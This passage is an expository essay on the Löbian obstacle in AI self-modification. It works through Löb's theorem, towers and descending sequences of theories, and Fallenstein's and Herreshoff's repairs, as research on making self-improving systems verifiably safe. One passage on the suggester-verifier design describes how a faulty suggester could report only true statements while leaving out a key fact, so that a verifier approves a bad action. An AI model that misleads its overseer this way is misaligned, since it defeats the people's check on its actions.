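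The parent can try to do so in two steps. By reading S's code, it establishes that S writes a pair of numbers only after proving that the pair meets the goal. It then needs the principle that whatever S proves is true, and this is where the Löbian obstacle arises. (The statement also holds for a successor that never writes anything, so a parent that wants the $20 must separately establish that S will act.)

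The researcher has to add this rule explicitly. In a known deterministic world, a parent with unlimited proof search could, in principle, prove exactly what S will do. The rule prevents the parent from relying on such a proof, because real parents would not have one.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that it is harder for an agent to affirm every judgement another agent might make about which actions are permitted than to accept one such judgement. Delegation requires the former. The difficulty becomes manageable if the second agent may think but not act. In the register example, the successor would report a pair of numbers, and the parent would decide whether to write them. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Such restrictions are sensible precautions and may be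 a good way to use a clever machine, but they drop part of the original question, which was about a successor that acts for itself.

Two agents that search for proofs in a fully known world are very far from real machines. The model still passes the test that the simulating parent failed, because the obvious solution to it does not work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not simply write down a parent that approved successors reasoning exactly as it did, so the model had kept at least one thing they did not understand. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to act on formal proofs alone, but it used proofs because it considered them the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

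### Hiding the difficulty in an undefined term

A model can also appear to include the hard part while leaving it unspecified. Suppose a researcher wants to repair AIXI's inability to reason about damage to itself, and writes the value of an action a as

V(a) = R(a) + D(a)

where R(a) is the reward to expect if the agent's program and hardware stay as they are, and D(a) is the expected gain or loss from any change that the action makes to the agent. The equation may well be true. But D(a) has to cover everything from dropping an anvil on the computer to installing a cleverer program, and the researcher hasn't explained how to calculate it. A programmer with unlimited computing power could write a procedure for R and would then get stuck.

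Naming the gap is harmless as long as everyone remembers it is a gap. But if later derivations treat D as a known quantity, the paper can easily fill up with correct algebra without making the problem any clearer. Requiring a solution to include a procedure for calculating D(a) from the agent's program and the rules of its world prevents this.

### Theorems that come too easily

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) twice notice that they have left out too much. They want a tiling result for agents that weigh probabilities instead of looking for proofs, and they use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

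One version of the theory has the agent choose a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation. For any policy π that involves self-modification, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If expected utility depends only on outward behaviour, π and eff(π) are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". The agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so the question of whether it can trust its later decisions never arises.

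They therefore turn to a version that chooses each action separately, without knowing how it will choose in other situations. An agent like this can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes its other choice is probably red, it will press red, and it would have done better to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies. To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own action in that situation. This assumption allows another short proof, but they reject it too, because the agent now trusts its decisions only because it is assumed to believe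 they are good. The assumption has an exact definition, unlike D(a), but it hides the difficulty just as much.

Their third theorem comes closer to Vingean reflection. The agent knows that its action will be the output of its decision rule, but it need not know which action that will be. However, the theorem allows only self-modifications that change the response to a single observation and do not force further modifications. It also requires the agent to value the unknown output of its rule at least as highly as if it had already found the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it is "almost a violation" of the demand they set out to meet. They think a realistic theorem would need an account of agents that are uncertain about the results of their own computations.

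## Choosing the formal language, and why it is often first-order logic

A parent that cannot predict its successor's actions has to reason about proofs it has never seen. Modeling such a parent requires a language in which statements about proofs are easy to write and have known properties. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky says he chose first-order logic because logicians have been building tools for reasoning about proofs in first-order theories since Gödel's work of 1931.

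### The tools for reasoning about proofs

The first tool is Gödel's coding of formulas as numbers. Any coding will do if a machine can undo it. Suppose the symbols 0, ′ and = have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. To code a formula, take the prime numbers in order, raise each to the number of the symbol in that place, and multiply the results. The formula 0 = 0 becomes

2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270

and factorising 270 recovers the formula, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Changes to formulas become calculations. Putting a ′ at the end of 0 = 0, for instance, multiplies the code by 7² and gives 13,230, the code of the false formula 0 = 0′. A sequence of formulas gets a code in the same way, with the codes of the formulas as exponents, so "each line follows from earlier lines by a rule" turns into a long statement about factors and exponents. A program is also a string of symbols. PA can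 therefore express a statement such as "S writes a pair of numbers only after finding a proof that the pair meets the goal".

The diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. For any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝)

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ⌜G⌝ is the code of G. A sentence cannot simply have its own code written out inside it, because the code is far larger than any number in the sentence. The lemma uses a substitution instead. Let sub(n) be the number you get by taking the formula with code n, putting n in place of its variable x, and working out the code of the result. Now take the formula F(sub(x)) and let b be its code. Putting b in place of x gives F(sub(b)), and this sentence is G. By the definition of sub, the number sub(b) is the code of G, so G states that its own code has the property F.

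English allows the same trick. Take the phrase "is provable when it follows its own quotation" and put it after its own quotation:

"is provable when it follows its own quotation" is provable when it follows its own quotation.

This sentence states that a certain sentence is provable, and the sentence in question is itself.

If F is the property of having no proof, the lemma yields a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, where ¬ means "not". If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by checking the proof, and it would prove ¬□G from the equivalence. So PA, if consistent, never proves G. Self-reference of this kind looks contrived, but programs that reason about each other produce it naturally. When a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates meets an exact copy of itself, the statement C that it cooperates satisfies C ↔ □C. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of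 self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use the lemma to construct a theory that extends ZFC with axioms stating that the theory's own proofs can be trusted. Those axioms have to mention the theory they belong to. (The construction works, but the resulting theory is inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.)

The remaining tools are three rules for □, known as the derivability conditions. For a theory T such as PA, and any sentences φ and ψ:

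1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Condition 1 is the fact that if T proves φ, then T also proves that φ has a proof. Condition 2 holds because a proof of "if φ then ψ", followed by a proof of φ and one more step, is a proof of ψ. Condition 3 is condition 1 stated inside the theory, which means T proves that if φ has a proof, then T proves that φ has one.

In the two-register example, let φ be "the pair that S writes adds up to 8 and multiplies to 12", and let ψ be "the pair that S writes adds up to 8". T proves φ → ψ by elementary logic. Condition 1 then gives T ⊢ □(φ → ψ), and condition 2 gives T ⊢ □φ → □ψ. So a parent that learns that φ has a proof can conclude that ψ has one too, without seeing either proof or knowing the pair. None of the conditions lets the parent infer ψ from □ψ. That step needs the soundness schema. Löb's theorem, which requires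 only the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, shows how little of that schema a theory can prove about itself.

A shared language also makes mistakes easier for strangers to find. One reader of the draft objected to a footnote that seemed to claim that only a stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent. Gerhard Gentzen had proved PA consistent in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. Another reader suggested a simpler counterexample, which adds the axiom "PA is consistent" to a very weak arithmetic without induction. Establishing that the resulting theory does not include PA took several more comments, but everyone involved knew what would settle the question.

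Fallenstein and Soares concede that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment in formal logic, but they give two reasons for starting there. First, logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, even if it handles the physical world badly, and they expect self-improving machines to use some form of it when they need very high confidence in a property of a later version's code. Second, they expect many features of their analysis to reappear in systems that do not use proofs, though this has to be tested separately for each difficulty they identify.

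Participants in the 2013 discussion disagreed about the choice. One commenter called logic by far the most expressive language known, and so a natural starting point for saying anything formal about thought. A statistician whom the others address as Jacob thought logic clouded the issues. He expected a workable theory of probability for limited reasoners to operate "locally rather than globally" and so avoid most of the trouble with self-reference, though he admitted this was a vague intuition.

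### What first-order logic represents badly

Yudkowsky's exception for computer chips has a physical basis. A chip uses energy to hold each of its memory cells at 0 or 1, so "this register holds 2" is either true or false. Few things outside a chip are like that. A sentence such as "the bridge is safe" needs a threshold, and a rule such as "the motor starts when the switch closes" has exceptions that nobody can list in full. An engineer who saw the motor fail to start would conclude that the rule usually holds. But if an agent has taken the rule as an axiom, the failure it observes contradicts its axioms, and from that contradiction it can prove that every plan is safe.

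The other cost is that proof is monotonic, meaning that new premises never overturn an earlier conclusion. If T ⊢ φ and T′ contains all the axioms of T, then T′ ⊢ φ, since a proof in T is already a proof in T′. Probabilities behave differently. Return to the registers, where a correct pair pays $20 and a wrong one costs $1,000, and suppose that the parent judges successors by a test. Of 1,000 successors that passed, 990 turned out to be sound. Building one that has passed is worth, on average,

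0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1000 = $9.80

so the parent should build it. Then the parent learns that this successor belongs to a group of 40 that had access to the test questions, of which only 32 were sound. The average becomes

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 1000 = −$184

and the parent should not build it. The successor still passed the test, and the earlier calculation contained no mistake. It left out something that mattered.

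This affects how one can divide up an agent. Fallenstein and Soares study a design with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester is clever but not fully trusted. After an observation o, it proposes an action a together with a proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

where EU is expected utility and f(o) is a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The verifier checks the proof and carries out a if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback. A simple verifier can supervise a very clever suggester in this way, because nothing the suggester has left out could make a valid proof invalid. With probabilistic arguments the protection disappears. A faulty suggester could report that a successor passed the test and omit that it had access to the questions. Every statement in the report would be true, and the verifier would approve a bad action.

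The design allows for uncertainty about the world, but puts all of it inside the function EU, which averages over possible environments. The agent only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, and never has to calculate its value for a particular action. This works because first-order logic can be used to prove that one quantity is at least as large as another even when no computer could work out either. The drawback is that someone has to fix the probabilities in the definition beforehand, and the agent has to prove an exact inequality about them. An agent that could only estimate expected utility from the considerations it happened to think of would run into the problem of the faulty report again. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* accordingly gives non-monotonicity as the reason that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not yet describe a probabilistic version of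 their agents.

### Risks that accumulate over many modifications

Yudkowsky's second reason for taking proof seriously does not depend on how convenient the tools are. He argues that a self-modifying AI should not run a significant new risk of catastrophe each time it changes itself. In the discussion, a defender of the paper described the aim as a billion successive modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure.

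If each of n modifications has an independent chance p of going fatally wrong, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

With p at one in a billion and n at a billion, pn is 1, and the result is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. To keep the total under 1%, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Testing cannot easily establish probabilities this small. To be 95% confident that a risk is below one in a billion, you need about three billion trials without a failure, in conditions that match actual use. Here, a single failure might be a catastrophe.

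Proofs fail differently, since many may fail together if their shared axioms are false. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong, for example because they misdescribe the chip, and that any modification proved safe from true axioms is safe. Then the chance that something goes wrong is at most 1%, whether the agent modifies itself once or a billion times, because all the proofs hold if the axioms are true. Yudkowsky describes proofs as only as strong as their axioms, and limits the argument to certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of development, carried out inside the highly deterministic environment of a chip.

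The 1% figure depends on assumptions that are easy to break. At every step, there is a new risk that a stray particle flips a bit in the proof checker. If the agent moves to new hardware, it needs new axioms to describe it, and these could be wrong too. The successors must also be able to keep relying on the same axioms. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* assumes that all the agents share their axioms when it defines trust for the logical case, and the Löbian obstacle arises under exactly that assumption. So the compounding argument explains why one would want proofs that cover a long line of successors, but the paper's main result makes such proofs hard to obtain.

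Commenters also questioned whether proof was the only way to stop risks from accumulating. One pointed out that the risk does not have to be negligible at each step if it falls fast enough. Risks that shrink tenfold each time, such as 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, add up to 0.0111…, so the total chance of failure is about 1.1% even over infinitely many steps. This is correct, but a slower fall may not be enough. If the risk at step n is 0.01/n, it also shrinks towards zero, yet the total chance of failure passes 19% by the billionth step and eventually approaches certainty. And if a tenfold fall stops at one in a billion, because of some source of error that the agent cannot remove, the next billion steps again carry a 63% chance of failure.

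Another participant asked why the risks should fall. The commenter who had proposed shrinking risks compared the situation to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and then grew almost continually. A cleverer successor might plausibly check its changes better than its parent did, but it might also attempt harder changes. The comparison with China gives no reason to expect anything near a tenfold improvement at each step.

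Jacob's proposal was to use a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. In such a process, every step towards failure is balanced in probability by a step away from it. A participant whom he calls Benja worked out what this might mean, using the example of a civilisation that wants to survive for ever. Let X be the fraction of the universe's resources that it controls, a number between 0 and 1. If X ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the civilisation finds a strategy under which the expected value of X at the next step is never lower than X is now. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value at any later time cannot exceed the probability that it is above 0 at that time. Therefore

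P(X later > 0) ≥ E[X later] ≥ X now

and a civilisation that starts with nine tenths of the resources has at least a 90% chance of never losing everything, however many steps it takes. (Jacob noted that a process whose expected value may rise but not fall is strictly a submartingale.) For an AI, X would be some measure of its quality that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe.

Benja doubted that this helped, because it seemed to restate the goal of avoiding an independent risk at each step without explaining how to achieve it. The doubt is well founded, because if X had a constant risk of dropping to 0, it would have to rise at every step the civilisation survived to keep its expected value from falling, and it would eventually have to exceed 1. The condition therefore excludes constant risks by definition. Jacob replied that a restatement can still suggest methods. For example, an agent might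 accept a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much.

A defender of the paper then asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, since a test result stops being a guarantee when circumstances change. Jacob answered that not every statistical test assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Neither side had a worked-out agent as an example. The exchange leaves good reason to seek some guarantee that covers all the steps together, but little reason to insist that it be a proof.

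### Other languages for the same question

One commenter asked why a model in logic should be more relevant to safe AI than a model of a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions based on which scores lead to wins. The reply was that a paper on economies could be interesting too, if it showed how one economy could build another while all prices still derived from a fixed set of prices for goods valued for their own sake. The important thing was to have an exact starting point whose failures one could state. On this view, the choice of language partly determines which failures will be visible, and the two-register problem looks quite different in different languages.

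Provability logic is the simplest option. It keeps □, the words "and", "not" and "if", and letters that stand for whole sentences, but drops numbers and quantifiers. A single letter g, meaning "the goal is met", replaces the registers, and the parent's problem is whether it can infer g from □g. A computer can decide whether any formula of provability logic is a theorem, which is impossible for PA, so the language is well suited to programs that decide by looking for proofs about each other. But it can't express the parent's actual conclusion about every a and b that S might write, and it treats a ten-line proof the same as one too long for any computer to store.

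Probability over logical sentences lets an agent be uncertain about mathematics. The agent could give "the trillionth digit of π is 7" a probability of one tenth until it calculates the digit. But the standard rules of probability require every provable sentence to have probability 1, so they forbid this if the agent's axioms settle the digit. An agent that follows these rules is logically omniscient, and the register problem disappears. Relaxing the rules brings back the uncertainty, but participants in the 2013 discussion disagreed about what should replace them. One doubted that anyone yet knew whether probabilities were the right tool. Probability still avoids some of the limits on proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents tile.

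Markov decision processes are the usual language of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They describe the world as a set of states. In state s, an action a brings a reward R(s, a) and leads to each next state s′ with a known probability P(s′ | s, a). The value of a state is

V(s) = max(a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ(s′) P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This handles chance and trade-offs well, and for a small world a laptop can solve it. The trust problem disappears, though, because V(s′) contains another max. The equation assumes that whoever acts in the next state will choose the best action. If building S is an action, the parent's calculation takes for granted that S will write 2 and 6.

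Fallenstein and Soares identify the same assumption in AIXI, which takes it as given that its future versions will maximise expected utility. They prefer to start from a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent's next policy is itself something that the environment produces, with probability

ρ(next policy | all policies so far)

Here the agent must become confident that its later versions will behave well, as it would with any other part of the world. It can use the same calculation to compare a complete redesign with leaving its code unchanged. The framework specifies the best initial policy, but not how an agent could establish that a particular policy is good. For that, Fallenstein and Soares return to proofs in first-order logic.

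Game theory describes players, their possible moves and what each player gains from every combination of moves. It is the natural choice for modelling conflicts of interest. In the register problem, though, parent and successor want the same thing, so their payoffs are always equal. The textbook method works backwards from the last move. S chooses the pair with the highest payoff, so the parent builds S. This again assumes that S can find the right pair, and the parent's only remaining worry would be about S's motives, which the 2013 model holds fixed. Game theory becomes much more useful if the successor might have its own goals, or if several machines with different owners are deciding whether to trust one another.

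## Worked example: deriving the difficulty and judging the repairs

In first-order logic, the parent's problem fits on a few lines, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper derives the Löbian obstacle from them. Suppose that a parent P and a successor S both reason in a theory T that includes PA. Write Does(b) for "S takes action b" and Good(b) for "action b achieves the goal". P will build S only if it can prove in T that everything S does is good:

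∀b (Does(b) → Good(b))

where ∀b means "for every b". P has to prove this without working out which action S will take.

S takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. P can read S's program, and T is well suited to reasoning about programs, so P can prove

(A) ∀b (Does(b) → □Good(b))

This is nearly what P needs, except that it has □Good(b) in place of Good(b). To get rid of the box, P also needs

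(B) ∀b (□Good(b) → Good(b))

which belongs to T's soundness schema, here with a variable in the formula. From (A) and (B), one step of logic gives the conclusion.

Anyone who trusts T believes (B), and the designers of P relied on (B) when they decided that an agent acting only on proofs in T would be safe. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument its designers used to justify the agent. But P has to carry out that argument in T, and T does not prove (B).

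The two-register example shows why. T can prove that the pair 1 and 1 does not meet the goal. For this pair, (B) states that if T proves the pair good, then it is good. If T could prove (B), it could therefore also prove that it never proves the pair good. As with 0 = 1, this would amount to a proof of T's own consistency, which T cannot give. So T cannot prove (B) if it can prove that even one action is bad.

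With harder goals, T may be unable to prove which actions are bad, and then this argument does not apply. Löb's theorem covers those cases too.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955, in answer to a question by Leon Henkin about sentences that state their own provability. It applies to any theory T that satisfies the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

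In other words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if I am provable, then φ". The diagonal lemma guarantees that there is such a sentence, for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

1. L → (□L → φ). This is half of what the diagonal lemma gives.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has proved line 1, so by condition 1 it also proves that line 1 has a proof.
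3. □L → □(□L → φ). Condition 2 lets T split the box in line 2. If L has a proof, so does "if L is provable, then φ".
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Condition 2 splits the box again.
5. □L → □□L. This is condition 3. If L has a proof, then it is provable that L has a proof.
6. □L → □φ. Line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 asks for. So a proof of L would guarantee a proof of φ.
7. □φ → φ. This is the theorem's assumption, which appears here for the first time.
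8. □L → φ. Lines 6 and 7 together give this.
9. L. Line 8 is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
10. □L. By condition 1, T proves that L has a proof.
11. φ. Lines 8 and 10 give φ.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false. Only line 7 depends on trust, and T must prove it. If □φ → φ were true but T could not prove it, line 9 would not be a theorem, so condition 1 would not apply to it. This is how every instance of PA's soundness schema can be true even though PA proves so few of them.

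If T proved (B), it would prove □Good(b) → Good(b) for each particular action b, and by Löb's theorem it would prove Good(b) as well. P could therefore trust S only if every action achieved the goal, which would leave S with nothing to work out. Giving T its own soundness schema as extra axioms would make it inconsistent, and P would then approve every action. This difficulty for a parent and successor that share a consistent theory is called the Löbian obstacle.

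Fallenstein and Soares reach the same point with agents that take a fallback action unless they can prove another action at least as good. Suppose the parent has shown that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own. It must still show that the successor's actual choice is at least as good as the successor's fallback. This is trivial if the successor finds no proof, because it then takes the fallback. If it finds a proof, the parent needs to know that what the successor proved is true. When the two share a theory, Löb's theorem implies that the parent can know this only if it can prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. The parent therefore cannot approve even a rewrite that seems obviously harmless.

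They also find the obstacle in an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is. The machine cannot verify a new version that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, because it cannot prove that its present theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might prove anything and, by luck, approve the best possible policy, and it cannot rule this out.

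One tempting way round is to loosen the rule that the agents follow. Call an action acceptable if it is good, or if T proves that it is acceptable:

OK(b) ↔ (Good(b) or □OK(b))

A parent that learns its successor has proved OK(b) can now conclude OK(b) from the definition. But then T proves □OK(b) → OK(b) for every b, so by Löb's theorem it proves OK(b) for every b. The agents therefore accept any action, including ones that would wreck the goal. The rule has become a sentence that states its own provability, the kind Henkin had asked about.

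### A tower of theories

T cannot prove its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can prove it. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ together with the schema for T₁, and so on. A parent reasoning in T₇ can prove (B) for a successor reasoning in T₆, so the derivation succeeds. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that these theories are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that their consistency follows if a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a very large kind of infinite number) exists, which is the usual assumption for proving that ZFC is consistent.

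The levels eventually run out. An agent that starts at T₇ can rewrite itself seven times, after which its successor reasons in T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting higher only delays this. A parent that reasons in a theory combining all the levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can approve a successor at any numbered level, but it has to choose one, perhaps level one billion, and the levels decrease from there. Logicians label still higher levels with infinite numbers called ordinals, but these don't help either, since every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

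Each step down also loses mathematical strength, so an agent that builds a successor one level down may give up theorems that it could have used. This is easiest to see in a tower that starts from PA. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones by fixed rules after every cut. The hydra eventually dies, whichever heads the player chooses. For each height h, PA can prove that any strategy a program could follow beats every hydra of height h, but it cannot prove the general statement that such strategies beat hydras of every height. The next theory up can prove the general statement, because PA proves that for every h it has a proof for height h, and the next theory adds that whatever PA proves is true.

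The tower is a poor model of self-improvement because every successor has to be mathematically weaker than its parent. Still, a billion rewrites might be enough for a practical machine, and ZFC at the bottom of the tower is strong enough for ordinary mathematics.

### A descent with no bottom

Instead of counting down to a last theory, one could try numbering the theories upwards without end. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof in Tₙ", and let

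Tₙ = PA + all statements of the form ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x))

An agent using T₀ can then approve a successor using T₁, which can approve one using T₂, and so on forever. No theory in the sequence contains its own soundness schema, and all of them look equally strong.

Exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition, but every theory in it is inconsistent. The definition seems circular because T₀ is defined in terms of T₁, T₁ in terms of T₂, and so on without end. Its uniqueness follows from a result by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, which Stiennon writes up in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

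Löb's theorem is again responsible. Let X be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves X. Each Tₙ includes PA, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But each Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is what its soundness axiom for 0 = 1 amounts to. Each Tₙ is therefore inconsistent, so X is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable in PA, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Since PA does prove X, the argument above shows that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

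The argument also works for many other sequences. If a computer could list a sequence of theories extending PA, and PA proves the single statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", then the theories cannot all be consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit this general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. It does not rule out a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next one consistent but PA cannot prove that they all do.

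### Herreshoff's guarded descent

Marcello Herreshoff's repair uses the loophole. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The new theories make every soundness axiom conditional on ψ(n):

Tₙ = PA + all statements of the form ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x))

Assume that ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. Then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each instance. It can prove ψ(12), for example, by decoding the number 12 and checking that it is not such a proof. So T₁₂ can remove the guard from its own axioms and derive the full soundness schema for T₁₃, and the same holds for every other theory in the sequence. But to prove that all of them can do this, PA would have to prove ∀n ψ(n), which states that ZF is consistent. PA can't prove this, so the argument that refuted the plain descent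 no longer works.

Blocking one argument does not show that the theories are consistent, but another neat argument does. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n codes a contradiction, and the guard on Tₙ fails. The soundness axioms of Tₙ now have no force, so Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus the soundness of PA, Tₙ₋₂ is one level higher, and so on back to T₀. In other words, if ZF is inconsistent, the start of the endless descent is just a finite tower, and ZF can prove that such towers are consistent. This means ZF has proved:

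If ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent.

The contrapositive is "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it was, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which ZF cannot do if it is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the later theories follows one at a time. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that as well, contradicting its own theorem that T₁ is consistent.

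Agents that use these theories can keep building successors forever, and the mathematics they trust never becomes weaker than PA. But every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" to each theory would make all the guards hold. PA could then prove that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent, so the enlarged theories would all be inconsistent, like those in the plain descent. Each original Tₙ therefore proves the negation of the added axiom.

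These theories are consistent but unsound, like PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in T₀ and wants to find a contradiction in ZF would approve a plan to go through the numbers in order, and would have a proof that the search will succeed, but the search would never end.

A cleverer guard would not remove the problem. Call a theory 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer can check the part after "such that". Every sound theory is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that a computer cannot list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. But if each program in a line writes the next, a computer can list their theories. A theory that proves the full soundness schema for its successor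 also proves that the successor is 2-consistent. So if the line is endless, some theory in it is not 2-consistent, and the theory before it proves a falsehood. Every earlier theory then proves falsehoods too. If T₅ proves falsehoods, T₄ is wrong to prove the soundness schema for T₅, and so on down to T₀.

Łełyk and Walsh also reproduce a theorem of pure logic by Albert Visser, who constructed an endless sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the soundness schema for the next. Their proof also uses a guard about contradictions in ZF, and Visser's theories are unsound as well. Passing on complete trust through an endless line of successors requires the false belief.

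### Sound theories for a narrower goal

If complete trust always brings false beliefs with it, a natural response is to pass on less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that does this. Each theory vouches only for the consistency of the next:

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent")

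The guard now refers to contradictions in ZFC, and a variation of Herreshoff's argument shows that all the theories are consistent. They are therefore also sound, because the only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA, a conditional statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, is true.

Consistency is enough when a single counterexample would show that a plan fails its goal. Suppose the goal is never to destroy the world, and a computer could work out whether the world still exists at any given time t. Suppose also that Tₙ₊₁ proves that a certain plan never destroys the world. If the plan destroyed the world at step 1,000, PA could prove this by calculation. Tₙ₊₁ includes PA, so it would prove this too and be inconsistent. The parent reasons in Tₙ and knows that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can conclude that the plan is safe.

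Fallenstein and Soares extend this to some goals that involve trade-offs. Let the agent receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and let the rewards count for less as time goes on, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The parent wants to know that the successor's plan earns at least as much as a fallback over an infinite future. No calculation can add up infinitely many rewards, but the claim is equivalent to a list of inequalities, one for every m and k:

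(reward from the plan up to step m) + 1/2ᵐ ≥ (reward from the fallback up to step k)

The term 1/2ᵐ is the most that all the steps after m could add. If a computer can calculate the rewards, it can check each inequality, and a single failure would refute the claim. So an agent in Tₙ can trust a proof of the claim in Tₙ₊₁.

Each successor still loses some proving power, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not prove this itself. But Fallenstein shows that the theories eventually stop getting weaker by one standard measure, the ordinal that logicians assign to a theory to express its strength. The ordinals in this sequence never increase, and they cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on they are all the same. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories have the same ordinal as PA, but had not yet checked.

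This repair does not cover a goal such as "eventually find a cure", because no finite observation refutes it. A somewhat stronger repair may be possible. According to Łełyk and Walsh, a computer can list an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next 1-consistent, and all are in fact 1-consistent. This gives enough trust for statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The theorem about 2-consistency sets the limit of such endless trust at the next level of complexity, with statements such as "for every margin of error there is a time after which the error always stays within it".

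### Fallenstein's parameter

Another of Fallenstein's repairs, which appears in the 2013 paper, uses one theory for all the agents. It adds to a true theory of arithmetic, such as PA, a new symbol κ that stands for some whole number. No axiom states which number it is. The resulting theory, Tκ, has these extra axioms:

κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ⁻(x))

Here □ means provable in Tκ itself, and φ⁻ is φ with every κ replaced by κ − 1. So if κ is positive, whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

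We can check that this is sound by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the axioms are trivially true. Now suppose the axioms are true when κ is 5. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is 5. This is what the axioms state when κ is 6, since they then say that whatever Tκ proves is true with 6 − 1 in place of κ. The same step works from any number to the next, so the axioms are true for every value of κ.

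Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent, because Tκ cannot prove that κ is positive. If it could, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

Suppose that each agent will act only after proving that no disaster will follow for κ steps. A parent is deciding at noon, one step takes an hour, and its successor will act at one o'clock. The parent knows from the successor's code that the successor will act only if Tκ proves that there will be no disaster for κ hours after one o'clock. If κ is positive, the parent can conclude that there will be no disaster for κ − 1 hours after one o'clock, which is until κ hours after noon, as the parent required. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way and with the same theory, so the theory does not get weaker from one generation to the next.

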